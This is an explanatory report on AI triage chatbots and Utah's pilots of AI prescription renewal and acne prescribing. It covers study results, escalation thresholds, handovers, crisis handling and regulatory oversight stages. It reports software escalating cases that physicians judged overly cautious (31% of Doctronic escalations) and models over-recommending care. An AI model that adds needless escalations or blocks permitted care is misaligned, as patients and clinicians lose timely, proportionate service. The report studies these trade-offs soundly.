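OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a consumer health version of its chatbot, on 7 January 2026. Within days, Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues tested it for a study in Nature Medicine, *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (2026). Clinicians wrote 30 scenarios in two versions each, one with just symptoms and history and one that added findings such as laboratory results. The researchers made 16 variants of each of these 60 versions by changing the patient's race and sex, barriers to care such as poor insurance, and misleading remarks from other people. This produced 960 responses. In each, ChatGPT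 Health had to choose one of four levels of urgency: stay at home, see a doctor within weeks, see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours, or go to the emergency department now.

In 33 of 64 responses to clear emergencies (51.6%), the AI system advised seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours. It also over-triaged non-urgent cases in 83 of 128 responses (64.8%), mostly by one level, and sent none of those patients to an emergency department.

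The 52% under-triage rate for emergencies comes from 64 responses to four vignettes about a worsening asthma attack or diabetic ketoacidosis (a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood). Asthma accounted for 28 of the 33 errors. In a supplementary test with stroke, anaphylaxis, meningitis and aortic dissection, none of ChatGPT Health's 128 responses under-triaged the patient. The 52% is therefore better read as evidence of a particular weakness with illnesses whose danger lies in how they are progressing, not as an estimate of how often the chatbot misses emergencies in general. In one asthma case, it called the patient's raised carbon dioxide "an early sign you're not ventilating well", then discounted it, partly because he could still speak in full sentences. *Safety Audit of a Large Language Model for Lay Self-Triage* describes a similar failure in a general-purpose model tested on Japanese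 cases, which repeatedly did not respond to red-flag symptoms with urgent advice.

Context mattered mainly in borderline cases. Remarks such as "My friend said it's nothing serious" raised the share of responses that shifted to a different level of urgency from 3.3% to 13.3%. Some remarks were falsely alarming rather than reassuring, and only 21 of the 40 shifts were towards less urgent care. Of the 32 shifts that followed a remark, 30 stayed within the range the physicians considered acceptable. Race, sex and barriers to care had no significant effect, though the study was too small to rule out important differences between groups. Adding test results raised overall accuracy from 54.6% to 77.9%, but did not help with the emergencies.

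OpenAI objected to the study's design. Its spokesperson Brianna Bower told Healthcare Brew (2026) that the study was "a misleading reflection of [ChatGPT Health's] performance in real-world scenarios". The company told Medical Economics that ChatGPT Health is built for conversations in which patients answer follow-up questions, and that only a limited number of users had access at the time.

A later retest partly supports the objection. In *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) ran the same 60 vignettes through six other models because ChatGPT Health was not available in their region. On the four emergency vignettes, 17% of responses under-triaged the patient in the original format, which forbade clarifying questions. The rate was 50% when the researchers rewrote the cases the way a patient would describe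 them and let the models answer freely, and 21% when the models had to answer the same rewritten messages with a single letter.

The free-text answers were mostly conditional. For the ketoacidosis case without test results, the typical advice was to check glucose and ketones at once, see someone that day, and go to the emergency department if the readings were high or unavailable. This was scored as recommending care within 24 to 48 hours. A physician who checked a sample rated such advice as appropriate and safe, so part of the measured failure is a disagreement about the right answer.

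The retest did not include ChatGPT Health, so none of this clears it. Responses to the asthma case without test results were also poor in every format, with at most four of 12 sending the patient to the emergency department. The single-letter format may be closer to the real task of automated care than it looks. A chatbot can tell a patient what to do in each of several circumstances, but a service that prescribes has to issue the medicine, refuse it or hand the patient to a human.

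### Where to set the threshold

Sensitivity and specificity describe an escalation rule. Sensitivity is the share of patients needing a clinician whom the software hands over, and specificity is the share of the other patients whom it handles itself. In an invented example, a service receives 10,000 requests, of which 100 need a clinician, and each handover takes ten minutes of a clinician's time.

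| | Permissive setting | Cautious setting |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 95% | 99% |
| Specificity | 90% | 70% |
| Correctly handed over | 95 | 99 |
| Missed | 5 | 1 |
| Handed over unnecessarily | 990 | 2,970 |
| Total handed over | 1,085 | 3,069 |
| Clinician time | 181 hours | 512 hours |

The cautious setting catches four more patients but adds 1,984 handovers, or about 83 hours of clinician time for each additional patient. Those hours show up in the company's payroll every month, whereas the company may never hear again from a patient harmed by a missed case. This pushes the company towards the permissive setting, even if nobody there intends to accept more risk. Lawsuits and regulation may push the other way, though more slowly.

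Caution also has clinical drawbacks. Under the cautious setting, a clinician sees 30 patients who did not need a handover for each one who did, and may start to review cases less carefully. Patients who go to an emergency department unnecessarily lose a day and add to the crowding.

Real models show the same trade-off. In tests by Hua and colleagues, GPT-5.5 with the short instruction failed to recommend professional care in 5.5% of cases that needed it, but recommended it in 56.9% of cases where it was unnecessary or premature. For Gemini Pro, the figures were 63.7% and 14.6%. Neither model would be good at deciding which patients need professional care. Changing the threshold for recommending care reduces one kind of error but increases the other, while asking better questions could reduce both.

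Overall accuracy is a poor measure of how well software judges urgency and decides when to hand a patient to a human. In the invented example, the permissive setting is right in 90% of cases and the cautious one in 70%. Software that never handed anyone over would be right in 99%, because only one request in a hundred needs a clinician. *Evaluation of Large Language Models for Emergency Triage in Urology* reports an accuracy of 89% on 50 written cases, but half of those were emergencies, so the result is little evidence of how the software would perform in a service where so few requests need a clinician.

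Missed cases are also hard to find afterwards, unlike unnecessary handovers, which a clinician sees and can complain about. Under the permissive setting, the software kept 8,915 patients, including the five it missed. If a doctor reviews a random one in twenty of those patients' records, there is about a 77% chance that the sample contains none of the five. Even if it contains one, the record may look sound because the software never asked the question that would have revealed the problem. To find the rest, the service would have to contact patients later or obtain hospital records.

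*Patient safety and health equity of AI-enabled triage tools in primary care*, a 2026 review by Alamoudi, Gai and colleagues, found only four studies of such tools with real patients that met its criteria. All four studied rule-based software, and none followed patients over time. In a Dutch study of 4,456 app users, the researchers could compare the app's advice with a nurse's in only 126 cases.

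### The handover itself

In the simplest handover, the software advises the patient with swollen lips to call an ambulance, and she has to make the call herself. Many people don't follow such advice. In a trial reported in *Technology-supported self-triage decision making*, participants who had misjudged a case and then received correct advice from the symptom checker Ada changed to the right decision only 37% of the time. Alamoudi and colleagues also describe an American COVID-19 tool. Of the patients it rated as emergencies, 53% did not visit an emergency department within 48 hours, though some of them may have been right not to go.

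A stronger handover connects the patient to the right person for the problem, such as an ambulance crew if the swelling is spreading or a doctor the next morning if the only concern is an old kidney test. Mukherjee and colleagues describe software that can transfer a call or book an appointment and then check that the action succeeded, for example by querying the appointment system. A service could likewise count a handover as complete only when a named clinician has accepted the case.

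How quickly a patient reaches a human depends on staffing. *Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence for Patient Self-Triage* tested the online symptom checker of NHS 111, the British urgent-care advice service. The checker under-triaged a case of acute angle-closure glaucoma, a sudden rise in eye pressure that can cause blindness, but it did offer a call with a nurse. The call could catch such an error, but only if the nurse rings soon enough. In a study of more than 500,000 health conversations with Microsoft's Copilot, cited by Hua and colleagues, questions about personal symptoms and emotional health increased in the evening and at night, when fewer clinicians are usually on duty.

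The clinician who receives the case needs the reason for the handover, the patient's own words, and the patient's medicines, location and telephone number. It also helps if the clinician knows what the software has already told the patient. A summary is quicker to read than a transcript but less trustworthy, because it can contain invented findings, as happened with Google's AI co-clinician. A transcript only helps if someone reads it, though, and some clinicians in the Boston study had no chance to read AMIE's, even though the appointments were booked in advance.

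Someone also has to decide beforehand what happens when no clinician answers. A patient with swollen lips should not wait in a queue, so the software needs a time limit after which it alerts a second clinician or directs her to emergency care. Someone must also decide whether to withhold the pending prescription. Withholding it is right for her, but another patient whose renewal is delayed by a minor query could run out of tablets.

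Patients also leave partway through, as many did with Google's visit-preparation chatbots. If this patient mentions the swelling and then closes the app, the case should stay open and a person should call her.

### Safety-netting

Most patients whom the software does not hand to a human will recover, but a few will get worse. Safety-netting means telling patients what to watch for and where to seek help in case they do. *Safety-netting communication during telephone consultations* (Edwards, Caddick and colleagues, 2026) measured how often family doctors do this, using recordings of 96 calls by 20 GPs at seven practices in south-west England.

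The GPs gave such advice in 58 of the 96 calls (60.4%) and for 72 of the 166 problems that patients raised. They gave it for about half of the problems they dealt with first, but for only 22% of those they dealt with third or later. Of the 93 pieces of advice, 60 included something specific, such as coughing up blood or a time limit. The rest were general, such as "if it gets worse, come back". The GP gave no timescale in 60 of the 93. Only four calls involved anything in writing. Notes were available for 53 of the calls with advice, and the GP had documented the advice in 34 of them.

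Patients' memories of the GP's advice were unreliable. When the GP had given advice, 69% of those asked remembered it, while 37% of those whose recordings contained no advice believed they had received some.

Software could do much of this more consistently. It could give specific, dated advice for every problem, send it in writing and store an exact copy. It could also message the patient after two days and detect if she had not replied. But more advice is not always better. When Hua and colleagues told ChatGPT that they felt dizzy and asked what to do, it gave self-care tips, then a long list of emergency symptoms. The questions it should have asked first came at the end, where a dizzy person might not reach them.

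Edwards and colleagues also conclude that the GPs usually kept clinical responsibility, which a message does not take on. In 72 of the 93 pieces of advice, the GPs told patients to come back to the practice, and in 22 of those to come back to the same GP. In 53 of the 93, the wording gave the clinician something to do, alone or with the patient, as in "I will have another look at it". The researchers did not judge whether the advice was medically right.

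Like a GP, an automated service can invite the patient back, but if she returns to the same software, it may repeat its mistake. A GP may also repeat a mistake, but can examine her the second time. In about a quarter of cases, patients resisted the advice or gave a reply that did not fit it, such as saying they would try to sort the problem out themselves. A clinician can notice this and urge them to follow the advice. Some follow-up also needs a person to act on it, because if a patient does not reply to the software's message, someone has to decide whether she has recovered or is too ill to answer.

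### Suicidal crisis

Suicidal crisis is the hardest case for an automated service, because the service must do more than recognise the danger. Weilnhammer and colleagues tested recognition with 112 written psychiatric cases. The 15 chatbots under-triaged the case in 23 of 415 responses to emergencies (5.5%, with a plausible range of 1.8% to 15.9%), each time recommending an assessment within 24 to 48 hours. In many of these responses, the chatbot identified severe deterioration but rated it less urgent because the person had no active suicidal intent or current violence. Across all cases, 763 of the 786 wrong answers overstated the urgency.

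The conditions were favourable because the instructions specified that the task was psychiatric triage and each message contained every relevant fact. The messages were typically more than 500 words long, whereas a person in crisis may type one line. The correct answers are also somewhat uncertain, since pairs of clinicians who rated the same case agreed only 63% of the time.

Ramaswamy and colleagues found that ChatGPT Health's banner for the American 988 crisis line appeared for only four of 14 vignettes about suicidal patients, though a fixed safeguard like this ought to be more consistent than a judgement of urgency. One vignette concerned a 27-year-old man who had thought about taking a lot of pills. The banner appeared in all 16 responses to his symptoms alone, but in none of the 16 when the researchers added normal blood test results, which don't indicate whether he will take the pills.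 Across the vignettes, the banner was also less reliable for patients who had a method in mind than for a patient who did not.

Even with a reliable banner, the patient still has to call for help. A clinician on video might see pills on the table or hear slurred speech, and can keep the patient talking while a colleague sends an ambulance. Software in a text chat has only what the patient types. Nobody can send an ambulance without knowing the patient's location, so a remote clinician is supposed to confirm it, and an automated service has even more reason to do so. The service should ask for an address and telephone number at the start, because someone in crisis may refuse to give them or stop replying. A general chatbot may have neither if the user is anonymous.

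If the app sent emergency services automatically, over-triage would bring ambulances or police to the homes of many people in no immediate danger, some of whom might never disclose such thoughts again. Somebody has to speak to the patient first, ask directly about intent and means, and stay on the line until help arrives or the danger has passed, so the service needs trained staff at every hour the app is open.

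## Renewing and starting prescriptions in Utah's pilots

In 2024 Utah's legislature created an Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy that can sign regulatory mitigation agreements, contracts that suspend specific state rules for one company's AI product for a limited time. According to the Office's *Frequently Asked Questions*, the agency that regulates the field must also agree, which in medicine is usually the state's Division of Professional Licensing.

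Five companies have signed such agreements for medical treatment. Software from Doctronic, Legion Health and August AI renews prescriptions. Nolla Health's software diagnoses acne and starts treatment, and Expect Fitness offers pelvic floor therapy through an app. Doctronic's pilot was the first, and physicians approved every renewal in the five months for which the state has released results. The Utah Department of Commerce had nevertheless used the phrase "autonomous AI" in the subtitle of the press release announcing the pilot, *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals* (2026).

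### A Doctronic renewal, step by step

The terms are in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC*. The parties signed it on 23 and 24 October 2025, though its title still includes the word "draft". The agreement incorporates Doctronic's proposal, which describes the workflow. It would work as follows for the patient who wants another 90 days' supply of lisinopril and whose last kidney test was three years ago.

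Before discussing her prescription, the software must tell her the company's name, that she is dealing with generative AI, how Doctronic will use her data, and how to complain to the Office. She opens a free account, and an outside service verifies her identity, which also stops one person from opening several accounts to collect several supplies. Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah* reports that patients must also confirm that they are physically in Utah, and that each renewal cost $4 at launch.

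Next she photographs her pill bottle or an old label. Image recognition software reads the medicine, dose and name on the label, and checks the name against her verified identity. If any of this fails, she gets a message that the software cannot help, with an email address for technical support. The system does not automatically alert a clinician that she may soon run out of tablets, although she can ask for a physician at any point.

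The software then checks Surescripts, a network that carries prescription records between pharmacies and prescribers. If her doctor has changed the dose since the pharmacy printed her label, the newer prescription should appear there, and the software must pass the case to a clinician licensed in Utah.

The software then takes an eight-part medication history. It confirms the medicine's name, dose, frequency and route, then the condition it treats, and asks whether the medicine is working. It asks about side effects and checks the patient's other medicines and supplements for interactions. It asks what has changed in her health and whether she has had the laboratory tests her medicine calls for. The last two parts cover allergies and any symptoms related to the medicine or the illness.

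The question about tests ought to uncover the old kidney result, but only if she remembers it correctly. Surescripts shows what pharmacies have dispensed. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (6 May 2026) lists what a full health record may contain that Surescripts does not reliably show: laboratory results, blood pressure readings taken in a clinic, new diagnoses that the patient doesn't mention, and hospital notes showing that a doctor has stopped a medicine. If she says her tests are up to date, the software cannot check her answer.

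The software then applies clinical guidelines to decide whether a renewal is appropriate. It must hand the case to a physician if the case falls outside the guidelines, information conflicts, or the patient's condition suggests a complication from the medicine. Otherwise the renewal goes to the pharmacy she has chosen, directly or after a physician approves it, depending on the stage of the pilot. Another language model reviews all conversations for quality and safety.

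The pharmacist sees that an AI system generated the renewal and can refer it to a Doctronic physician licensed in Utah. The doctor who first prescribed the lisinopril may not be told, because Doctronic leaves it to patients to inform their own doctors, co-founder Matt Pavelle told Managed Healthcare Executive (2026). Doctronic sends its refill data to Surescripts, so the doctor can find the renewal in a connected health record.

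### Which medicines the software may renew

The software may only renew prescriptions that a licensed clinician has already written. Each renewal lasts 30, 60 or 90 days, and the software may not change the dose. The agreement excludes controlled substances, such as opioids, which the law restricts because of the risk of misuse. After a limited number of renewals, the patient must see a clinician in person or remotely. The agreement does not fix that number, which depends on the medicine and the accepted standard of care.

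The formulary attached to the agreement has 192 entries. Many are low-risk products that Americans can buy without a prescription, such as vitamins, melatonin and antihistamines. Others can do serious harm if a patient's circumstances have changed. They include the anticoagulants apixaban and rivaroxaban, which can cause severe bleeding, and the steroid prednisone. The state later removed flecainide, a drug for irregular heart rhythms, and a headache medicine containing butalbital, a sedative.

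In its May memo, the Office says the formulary excludes drugs that require routine laboratory monitoring, which is hard to reconcile with the list. The formulary includes metformin, the blood pressure medicine lisinopril and five statins, yet the Office notes in the same memo that kidney results matter for metformin and some blood pressure medicines, and liver results for statins. The formulary also includes levothyroxine, a thyroid hormone for which doctors normally check blood levels.

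The contradiction matters because the Office relied on this exclusion when it decided how much of a patient's record Doctronic must see. The Office considered requiring access to a full health record or a free telehealth visit before any renewal, encouraging one or the other, or leaving the rules alone. It recommended encouragement. On a patient's first or second visit, Doctronic would suggest retrieving the record or booking a free appointment, and would note the reason if the patient declined. The Office argued that a strict requirement would add little safety because the formulary had already excluded the medicines for which a full record matters most.

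Its other, stronger argument is that a strict requirement could exclude people with no regular doctor, who may benefit most from the pilot. The Office cites an estimate that 22.1% of Utah adults have no primary care provider. But these patients are also the least likely to have anyone else checking their kidney function.

After members of the state's medical and pharmacy boards raised concerns, the Office proposed much tighter conditions for some higher-risk medicines. Before each refill of apixaban, rivaroxaban or clopidogrel, the software would ask about bleeding, signs of a stroke caused by bleeding, new painkillers and planned procedures. Any positive answer would send the case to a physician. The first fill would last 30 days, and the patient would have to see a physician at about day 90 and then have a physician review twice a year, with current blood results on file. Patients taking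 prednisone long term would see a physician at day 60 and then every quarter. Patients taking chlorthalidone, a diuretic, would need a blood test on file within 30 days of the first refill and a physician visit at day 90.

These conditions would restore regular medical review for the riskiest drugs, which is much of what the pilot's critics wanted. It is unclear how many of the conditions are in force. The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the Medical Licensing Board, lists better record requirements and a clarified process for certain drugs among the pilot's enhancements. But the Office's FAQ on changes to the Doctronic contract mentions only the two deletions from the formulary and a new rule for moving between stages.

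### Three stages of review

The agreement reduces human review in three stages. For the first 250 patients, a physician licensed in Utah reviews each renewal before it goes to the pharmacy. For the next 1,000 patients, the software sends renewals itself and physicians review every decision afterwards. After that, physicians review 5 to 10% of renewals each month, with a quarterly analysis of escalated cases and an annual review of the whole system.

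The first stage therefore has a clinician in the loop, and automated care begins in the second. If Doctronic processed 2,000 renewals in a month during the third stage, physicians would read 100 to 200 of them.

The agreement requires physicians to review every decision in the second stage, and the amendment described in the FAQ does not change this. Press accounts describe the stage differently. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that the company will check 10% of cases at that point, and Becker's reported that renewals would become autonomous once physicians had reviewed 250 in a class of medicines.

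The amendment changed when the second stage begins. According to the FAQ, the whole pilot could originally move to that stage once Doctronic had filled 250 prescriptions in total (the agreement counts patients, not prescriptions). Now each group of medicines moves separately, after 250 prescriptions in that group. The Office must still approve the move.

The amendment closes a gap in the original rule. Most of the first 250 patients might have wanted blood pressure tablets or antidepressants, and only a handful might have been taking an anticoagulant, but success with the common medicines would have moved anticoagulants to the second stage too. The formulary sorts its medicines into nine classes, including cardiovascular, mental health and anticoagulation. If the amendment uses the same classes, physicians would have to approve at least 2,250 prescriptions in advance, 250 in each class, before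 the entire formulary reached the second stage. Rarely requested groups might stay in the first stage for the whole pilot.

The 250 threshold measures only volume, however. The agreement requires Doctronic to track measures such as how often physicians agree with the software and how often pharmacists escalate a renewal, but it sets no minimum score for any of them. The Office therefore has wide discretion over when to reduce review.

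The original evidence for the pilot also had little to do with renewals. Doctronic's proposal relied on the urgent care study by Hayat and colleagues, which did not test whether software can detect when a medicine a patient has taken for years is no longer suitable.

### The first five months

Doctronic's pilot drew attention as a case of AI prescribing without doctors. Becker's, citing Politico, reported that the AI renewed prescriptions "without physician involvement", though later in the article it mentioned the initial review by physicians. Pavelle described the first stage more accurately to Fierce Healthcare: "Right now it's still humans in the loop, doctors in the loop". The pilot was still in that stage seven months after it began.

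In May 2026, the state published results for the first five months. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* and Fierce Healthcare both report the main percentages from the state's data sheet. The software recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing physician agreed with 91% of those recommendations. The software escalated the other 28% to a physician, for example because the patient needed new lab work. Physicians considered 69% of these escalations appropriate and 31% overly cautious.

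| Outcome | Per 100 requests |
|---|---|
| Software recommended renewal, and the physician agreed | About 66 |
| Software recommended renewal, and the physician wanted more information | About 6 |
| Software escalated, and the physician agreed | About 19 |
| Software escalated, and the physician thought it overly cautious | About 9 |

The physicians who disagreed with a recommended renewal wanted more information, such as a laboratory result to confirm that the medicine was still safe. They did not necessarily think the medicine was wrong. Surescripts lacks this kind of information, so a better conversation with the patient might not have solved the problem.

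A second physician then reviewed the disputed renewals and usually agreed with the software's recommendation. In 97% of recommended renewals, at least one physician found renewal appropriate. This second review could only raise the agreement rate, because it appears to have covered only the cases the first physician had questioned. Nobody seems to have checked whether the first physician had approved some renewals too readily.

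The same problem affects a claim in the state's slides that reviewers agreed with the AI as often as with each other. To test this properly, second physicians would also have needed to review a random sample of the renewals their colleagues had approved.

Neither news report gives the number of cases, although Fierce Healthcare calls the sample small. If the 91% came from 100 recommendations, the true rate could plausibly be from 84% to 95%. With 1,000 recommendations, the range would be 89% to 93%. Doctronic must report the numbers of accepted and denied requests to the Office every month, so the state should have the figures.

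The reviewers were also Doctronic's own physicians, and they judged each renewal on the information the software had collected, so they could easily have missed anything it didn't ask about. The state has started an independent evaluation, but its FAQ and slides give no results from it.

After the pilot had run for about three months, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy published a status report, *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. Neither Doctronic nor the public had reported a serious safety incident. Doctronic rated the risk in each disagreement between the software and a physician no higher than "minor-to-moderate". Outside testers who tried to misuse the system found potential vulnerabilities, but the Office judged that the safeguards made harm to typical users unlikely.

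These results are reassuring for a service in which a physician approves each prescription. They cannot show what would have happened without that approval, because a physician could stop any unsafe renewal before it reached the patient. The Office also acknowledged that it had no robust evidence of benefit. It had heard anecdotally that patients could use the service at any hour and in several languages, and that some pharmacists found it convenient, but it had left most measurement of benefit to later stages.

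### The Medical Licensing Board's objection

On 20 April 2026 the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026), which advises the Division of Professional Licensing, asked the state to suspend the pilot immediately. Its members complained that they had learned of the pilot only after it went live. Their main clinical argument was that a clinician should use a renewal to reassess treatment by checking whether the medicine still works, looking for side effects and new interactions, and adjusting the dose if necessary. The Board warned that without this reassessment, patients may stay on outdated or inferior treatment for months or years.

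The state refused the next day, in the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026). The directors of the Office and the Division replied that several medical professionals had reviewed the pilot before launch and that a physician was approving every renewal. They added that the software takes a full medication history each time, cannot change treatment, and must escalate complex cases. They invited the Board to examine the pilot's data and to help assess future proposals.

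The reply reasonably defended the first stage but did much less to address the Board's concern about the later stages, when software would approve renewals and a physician would review them afterwards or perhaps never. On those stages, the directors said only that the software would first have to prove safe.

The state made a fuller case in its May memo, which compared the pilot with how renewals work in practice. In many clinics, a doctor covering for a colleague works through a queue of refill requests with little individual review. Telehealth companies renew medicines for patients their doctors have never treated. In most states, including Utah, a pharmacist can supply an emergency refill without the prescriber's authorisation. Requiring full reassessment from Doctronic would hold it to a standard that many human prescribers do not meet.

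On this view, the software might even improve on current practice, because it asks about side effects and interactions at every renewal, while a doctor clearing a queue may not. Adam Oskowitz, Doctronic's other founder, went much further, telling Politico, as quoted by Becker's, that the system is "infinitely safer than a human doctor", but nothing in the published data supports that claim.

The Office acknowledged that the comparison has limits. An emergency doctor can examine the patient, and a local pharmacist may know her. Emergency prescriptions also tend to be short, whereas the pilot covers chronic illness, where a patient's earlier results matter most.

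The American College of Physicians (2026), which represents specialists in internal medicine, took up the Board's argument in a letter of 25 June. It pointed out that a refill request can reveal a worsening condition or a complication of treatment. It also argued that agreement rates alone do not establish safety, and opposed moving to autonomous renewals without independent evidence.

The Board and the College make the stronger argument about what a renewal is for. The software can detect that a patient needs reassessment, but it can only renew the same dose or pass the case on, so someone else must reassess her. Under Doctronic's system, the patient's own doctor may not learn that she asked for more tablets. If she had phoned the doctor's office instead, somebody there might have seen the old kidney result and booked a test. But the state is right that this often doesn't happen, and a patient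 who can't get a renewal may stop taking her medicine.

It is uncertain how much harm the pilot could prevent by speeding up renewals. The Office and Doctronic both cite an estimate linking about 125,000 American deaths a year to patients not taking their medicines as prescribed. Pavelle told Fierce Healthcare that about 30% of the problem comes from difficulty getting prescriptions, a figure that includes patients who cannot afford their medicine. Faster renewals would help only some of those people, and would do little for patients who forget their tablets or stop because of side effects.

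The two sides also argued about procedure. Eleven of the Board's 14 members had signed the letter, and the state objected that such recommendations should come out of public meetings. In July, the Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) reported that doctors were still wary of the pilot. A Russian summary of the agency's reporting, The Insider's *В штате США Юта ИИ будет выписывать рецепты без надзора человека*, adds that the Board's chair, Alan Smith, had learned of the launch from the news, and that Doctronic hoped to end physicians' checks soon. The Office eventually set up a working group with the Board, and the group now discusses new proposals before the state approves them.

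### Nolla Health: diagnosis and first prescriptions

When Doctronic's software renews a prescription, a clinician has already examined the patient, made a diagnosis and chosen the medicine. Nolla Health's software does all three itself, but only for acne. Nolla, which is based in New York, began offering AI-generated prescriptions in Utah on 5 October 2026, according to HealthDay (2026).

The patient scans her face with a phone and completes a medical history. The software scores her acne from the scan, on a scale from clear to severe. It then uses the score and her medical history to choose a treatment, and sends the prescription to a pharmacy. Before the pilot, licensed clinicians reviewed each scan and form and issued the treatment, and patients received recommendations within two to five days, according to Beauty Independent's *Fresh Off $4.5M Raise, This AI Startup Offers Acne Care*.

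The pilot covers eight medicines, all applied to the skin. The Office's FAQ lists tretinoin, clindamycin and azelaic acid as examples. The software may not prescribe any tablets, including hormonal treatments and isotretinoin, a powerful acne drug that can cause serious birth defects. It must also block or escalate patients who are under 18, pregnant or breastfeeding, and those with organ impairment or another reason to avoid the medicines. It must do the same for patients with severe or deeply nodular acne, which the agreement defines by a score above 3.5. On the scale dermatologists commonly use, 3 means moderate and 4 means severe, so patients with moderate acne can take part.

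Nolla's pilot also has three stages of review. Physicians approve every prescription for the first 100 patients before it goes out. For the next 400, the software sends prescriptions itself and a physician reviews them weekly. After that, a physician checks at least 10% each month, along with every adverse event or clinical disagreement. According to the state's FAQ, two independent physicians licensed in Utah must give approval in the first stage, though HealthDay refers to only one.

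To leave the first stage, Nolla must show that physicians agree with the software in at least 95% of cases and that it has missed no "hard stops", conditions that should have blocked the prescription. Over 100 patients, that would allow five disagreements. Detecting hard stops depends partly on what patients disclose. If a patient doesn't know she is pregnant, or doesn't mention it, the software can't detect it from a scan of her face, and the physicians reviewing her case would probably miss it too.

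The FAQ also requires companies running such pilots to report a severe adverse event or critical system failure within 24 hours. This pauses the automated process and returns the service to full physician review. Patients can request a free consultation with a physician at any time.

Nolla's software has a larger clinical role than Doctronic's, but its mistakes are likely to do less harm. Luis Wenus, Nolla's chief executive, argues that the most likely side effects are redness, dryness and peeling, and that some of the products are already sold without a prescription. That seems a fair assessment of the medicines, though a wrong diagnosis could still delay proper treatment for another skin disease. But a patient with the wrong cream is in much less danger than one who keeps taking an anticoagulant after developing a bleeding ulcer, so acne is a sensible place to test automated diagnosis.

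John Whyte, chief executive of the American Medical Association, told the Los Angeles Times, as quoted by HealthDay, that AI practising medicine alone should have to meet very high standards. He added, "I don't think they can meet that burden." Nolla was the first company in the state's scheme to consult the Medical Licensing Board before being approved, and a physician chosen by the Board will oversee the prescription reviews.

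Cost is part of the appeal. According to HealthDay, the app costs about $5 a month and custom-mixed medicines cost about $50 a month, while a typical dermatologist visit costs $150 to $300.

### Legion Health, August AI and Expect Fitness

Legion Health's software renews psychiatric medicines, such as SSRI antidepressants, for patients already taking them. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy presents the pilot as a response to shortages that leave up to 500,000 residents without adequate mental health care. The software cannot renew controlled substances or antipsychotics, start a new medicine, or change a dose. It must immediately pass a patient to a human clinician if the patient asks, or if it detects suicidal thoughts, signs of mania, severe side effects or pregnancy.

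Unlike Doctronic's agreement, Legion's requires the software to match reviewers' decisions at a minimum rate. A physician reviews the first 250 requests before any prescription goes out, and the match rate must exceed 98%, which allows at most four disagreements. The next 1,000 requests are reviewed after prescriptions go out, and the rate must exceed 99%, which allows at most nine. After that, the company moves to reviews of monthly random samples.

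Doctronic's results would not meet that standard. Its reviewers agreed with 91% of recommended renewals, or 97% counting a second opinion, and both figures are below Legion's first threshold. The two companies may define agreement differently, but the comparison is relevant because Doctronic's formulary includes many of the same antidepressants. A patient in Utah could ask either service to renew a sertraline prescription, but the two have different rules for reducing human review.

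The other two companies received approval at about the same time as Nolla. Vaidya (2026), in *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women's health*, reported on 6 October that the three new pilots could eventually provide medicines and care plans without human review. August AI would renew medicines for people with long-term conditions, under the same general rules as Doctronic and Legion. Expect Fitness would treat women with urinary incontinence, pelvic pain or pelvic floor problems after childbirth. Its software may assess patients, screen their symptoms and provide conservative exercises. It therefore makes treatment decisions but prescribes no drugs. Both companies need written approval from regulators before they reduce human oversight.

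The Utah Department of Commerce announced partnerships with third-party evaluators alongside the new pilots. According to the FAQ, outside evaluators will vet new proposals, while auditors and academic organisations will examine decision logs from the pilots that diagnose and treat. More companies may follow, since about 40 new proposals are awaiting evaluation, according to the state's slides.

### How far each pilot has progressed

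No published evidence shows that any of the five companies has moved beyond its first stage of review.

| Company | What the software does | Latest known position |
|---|---|---|
| Doctronic | Renews medicines from a list of about 190 | First stage after seven months; no later move announced |
| Legion Health | Renews psychiatric medicines | Approved; current stage not public |
| Nolla Health | Diagnoses acne and starts treatment | Opened to patients on 5 October 2026, with physicians approving prescriptions first |
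| August AI | Renews medicines for long-term conditions | Approved by October 2026; no reduction in oversight announced |
| Expect Fitness | Assesses patients and provides pelvic floor exercises | Approved by October 2026; no reduction in oversight announced |

It is also unclear whether Doctronic still has permission to continue. Its agreement ran for 12 months from the final signature on 24 October 2025. Under it, the company could request one extension of up to a year, at least 30 days before the end, and the Office had to decide before the term expired. The FAQ now allows up to two extensions. On 24 October 2026 the FAQ still described any continuation as a decision for the Office, and the state does not appear to have announced a decision since.

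If the Office grants no extension, the suspended rules apply again, and Doctronic's software could no longer authorise renewals itself. The company's physicians could presumably still renew prescriptions as ordinary telemedicine, using the histories the software collects. For patients, that might look much like the pilot's first stage.

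## Single-task services that run without a clinician in each case

Physicians approved every renewal in the only Utah pilot with published results, but in a few other services, software already makes decisions about real patients that no clinician checks. Each service performs only one task, such as judging a photograph of an eye, usually for patients whom a clinician has already diagnosed or referred. Companies' use of "autonomous" is again a poor guide to how much the software decides alone.

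### Diabetic eye screening

Diabetes can damage the blood vessels of the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye, and eventually cause blindness. Medical societies recommend yearly eye exams for people with diabetes, but many don't get them, partly because eye specialists are scarce. The American company Digital Diagnostics makes LumineticsCore, formerly IDx-DR, which looks for this damage, called diabetic retinopathy. *Artificial intelligence in retinal care*, a 2026 review, describes it as the first autonomous diagnostic AI in any medical specialty. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised it in April 2018.

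A staff member at a primary care practice photographs the retinas of an adult with diabetes, and software reports on the spot whether it has detected more than mild retinopathy. A patient with a positive result goes to an eye specialist. According to *Determinants for scalable adoption of autonomous AI*, no specialist or remote reading service needs to interpret the images. This is automated care because a patient with a negative result may go home without any clinician having looked at the images. But the software's result determines only whether the patient is referred, and the specialist decides on treatment.

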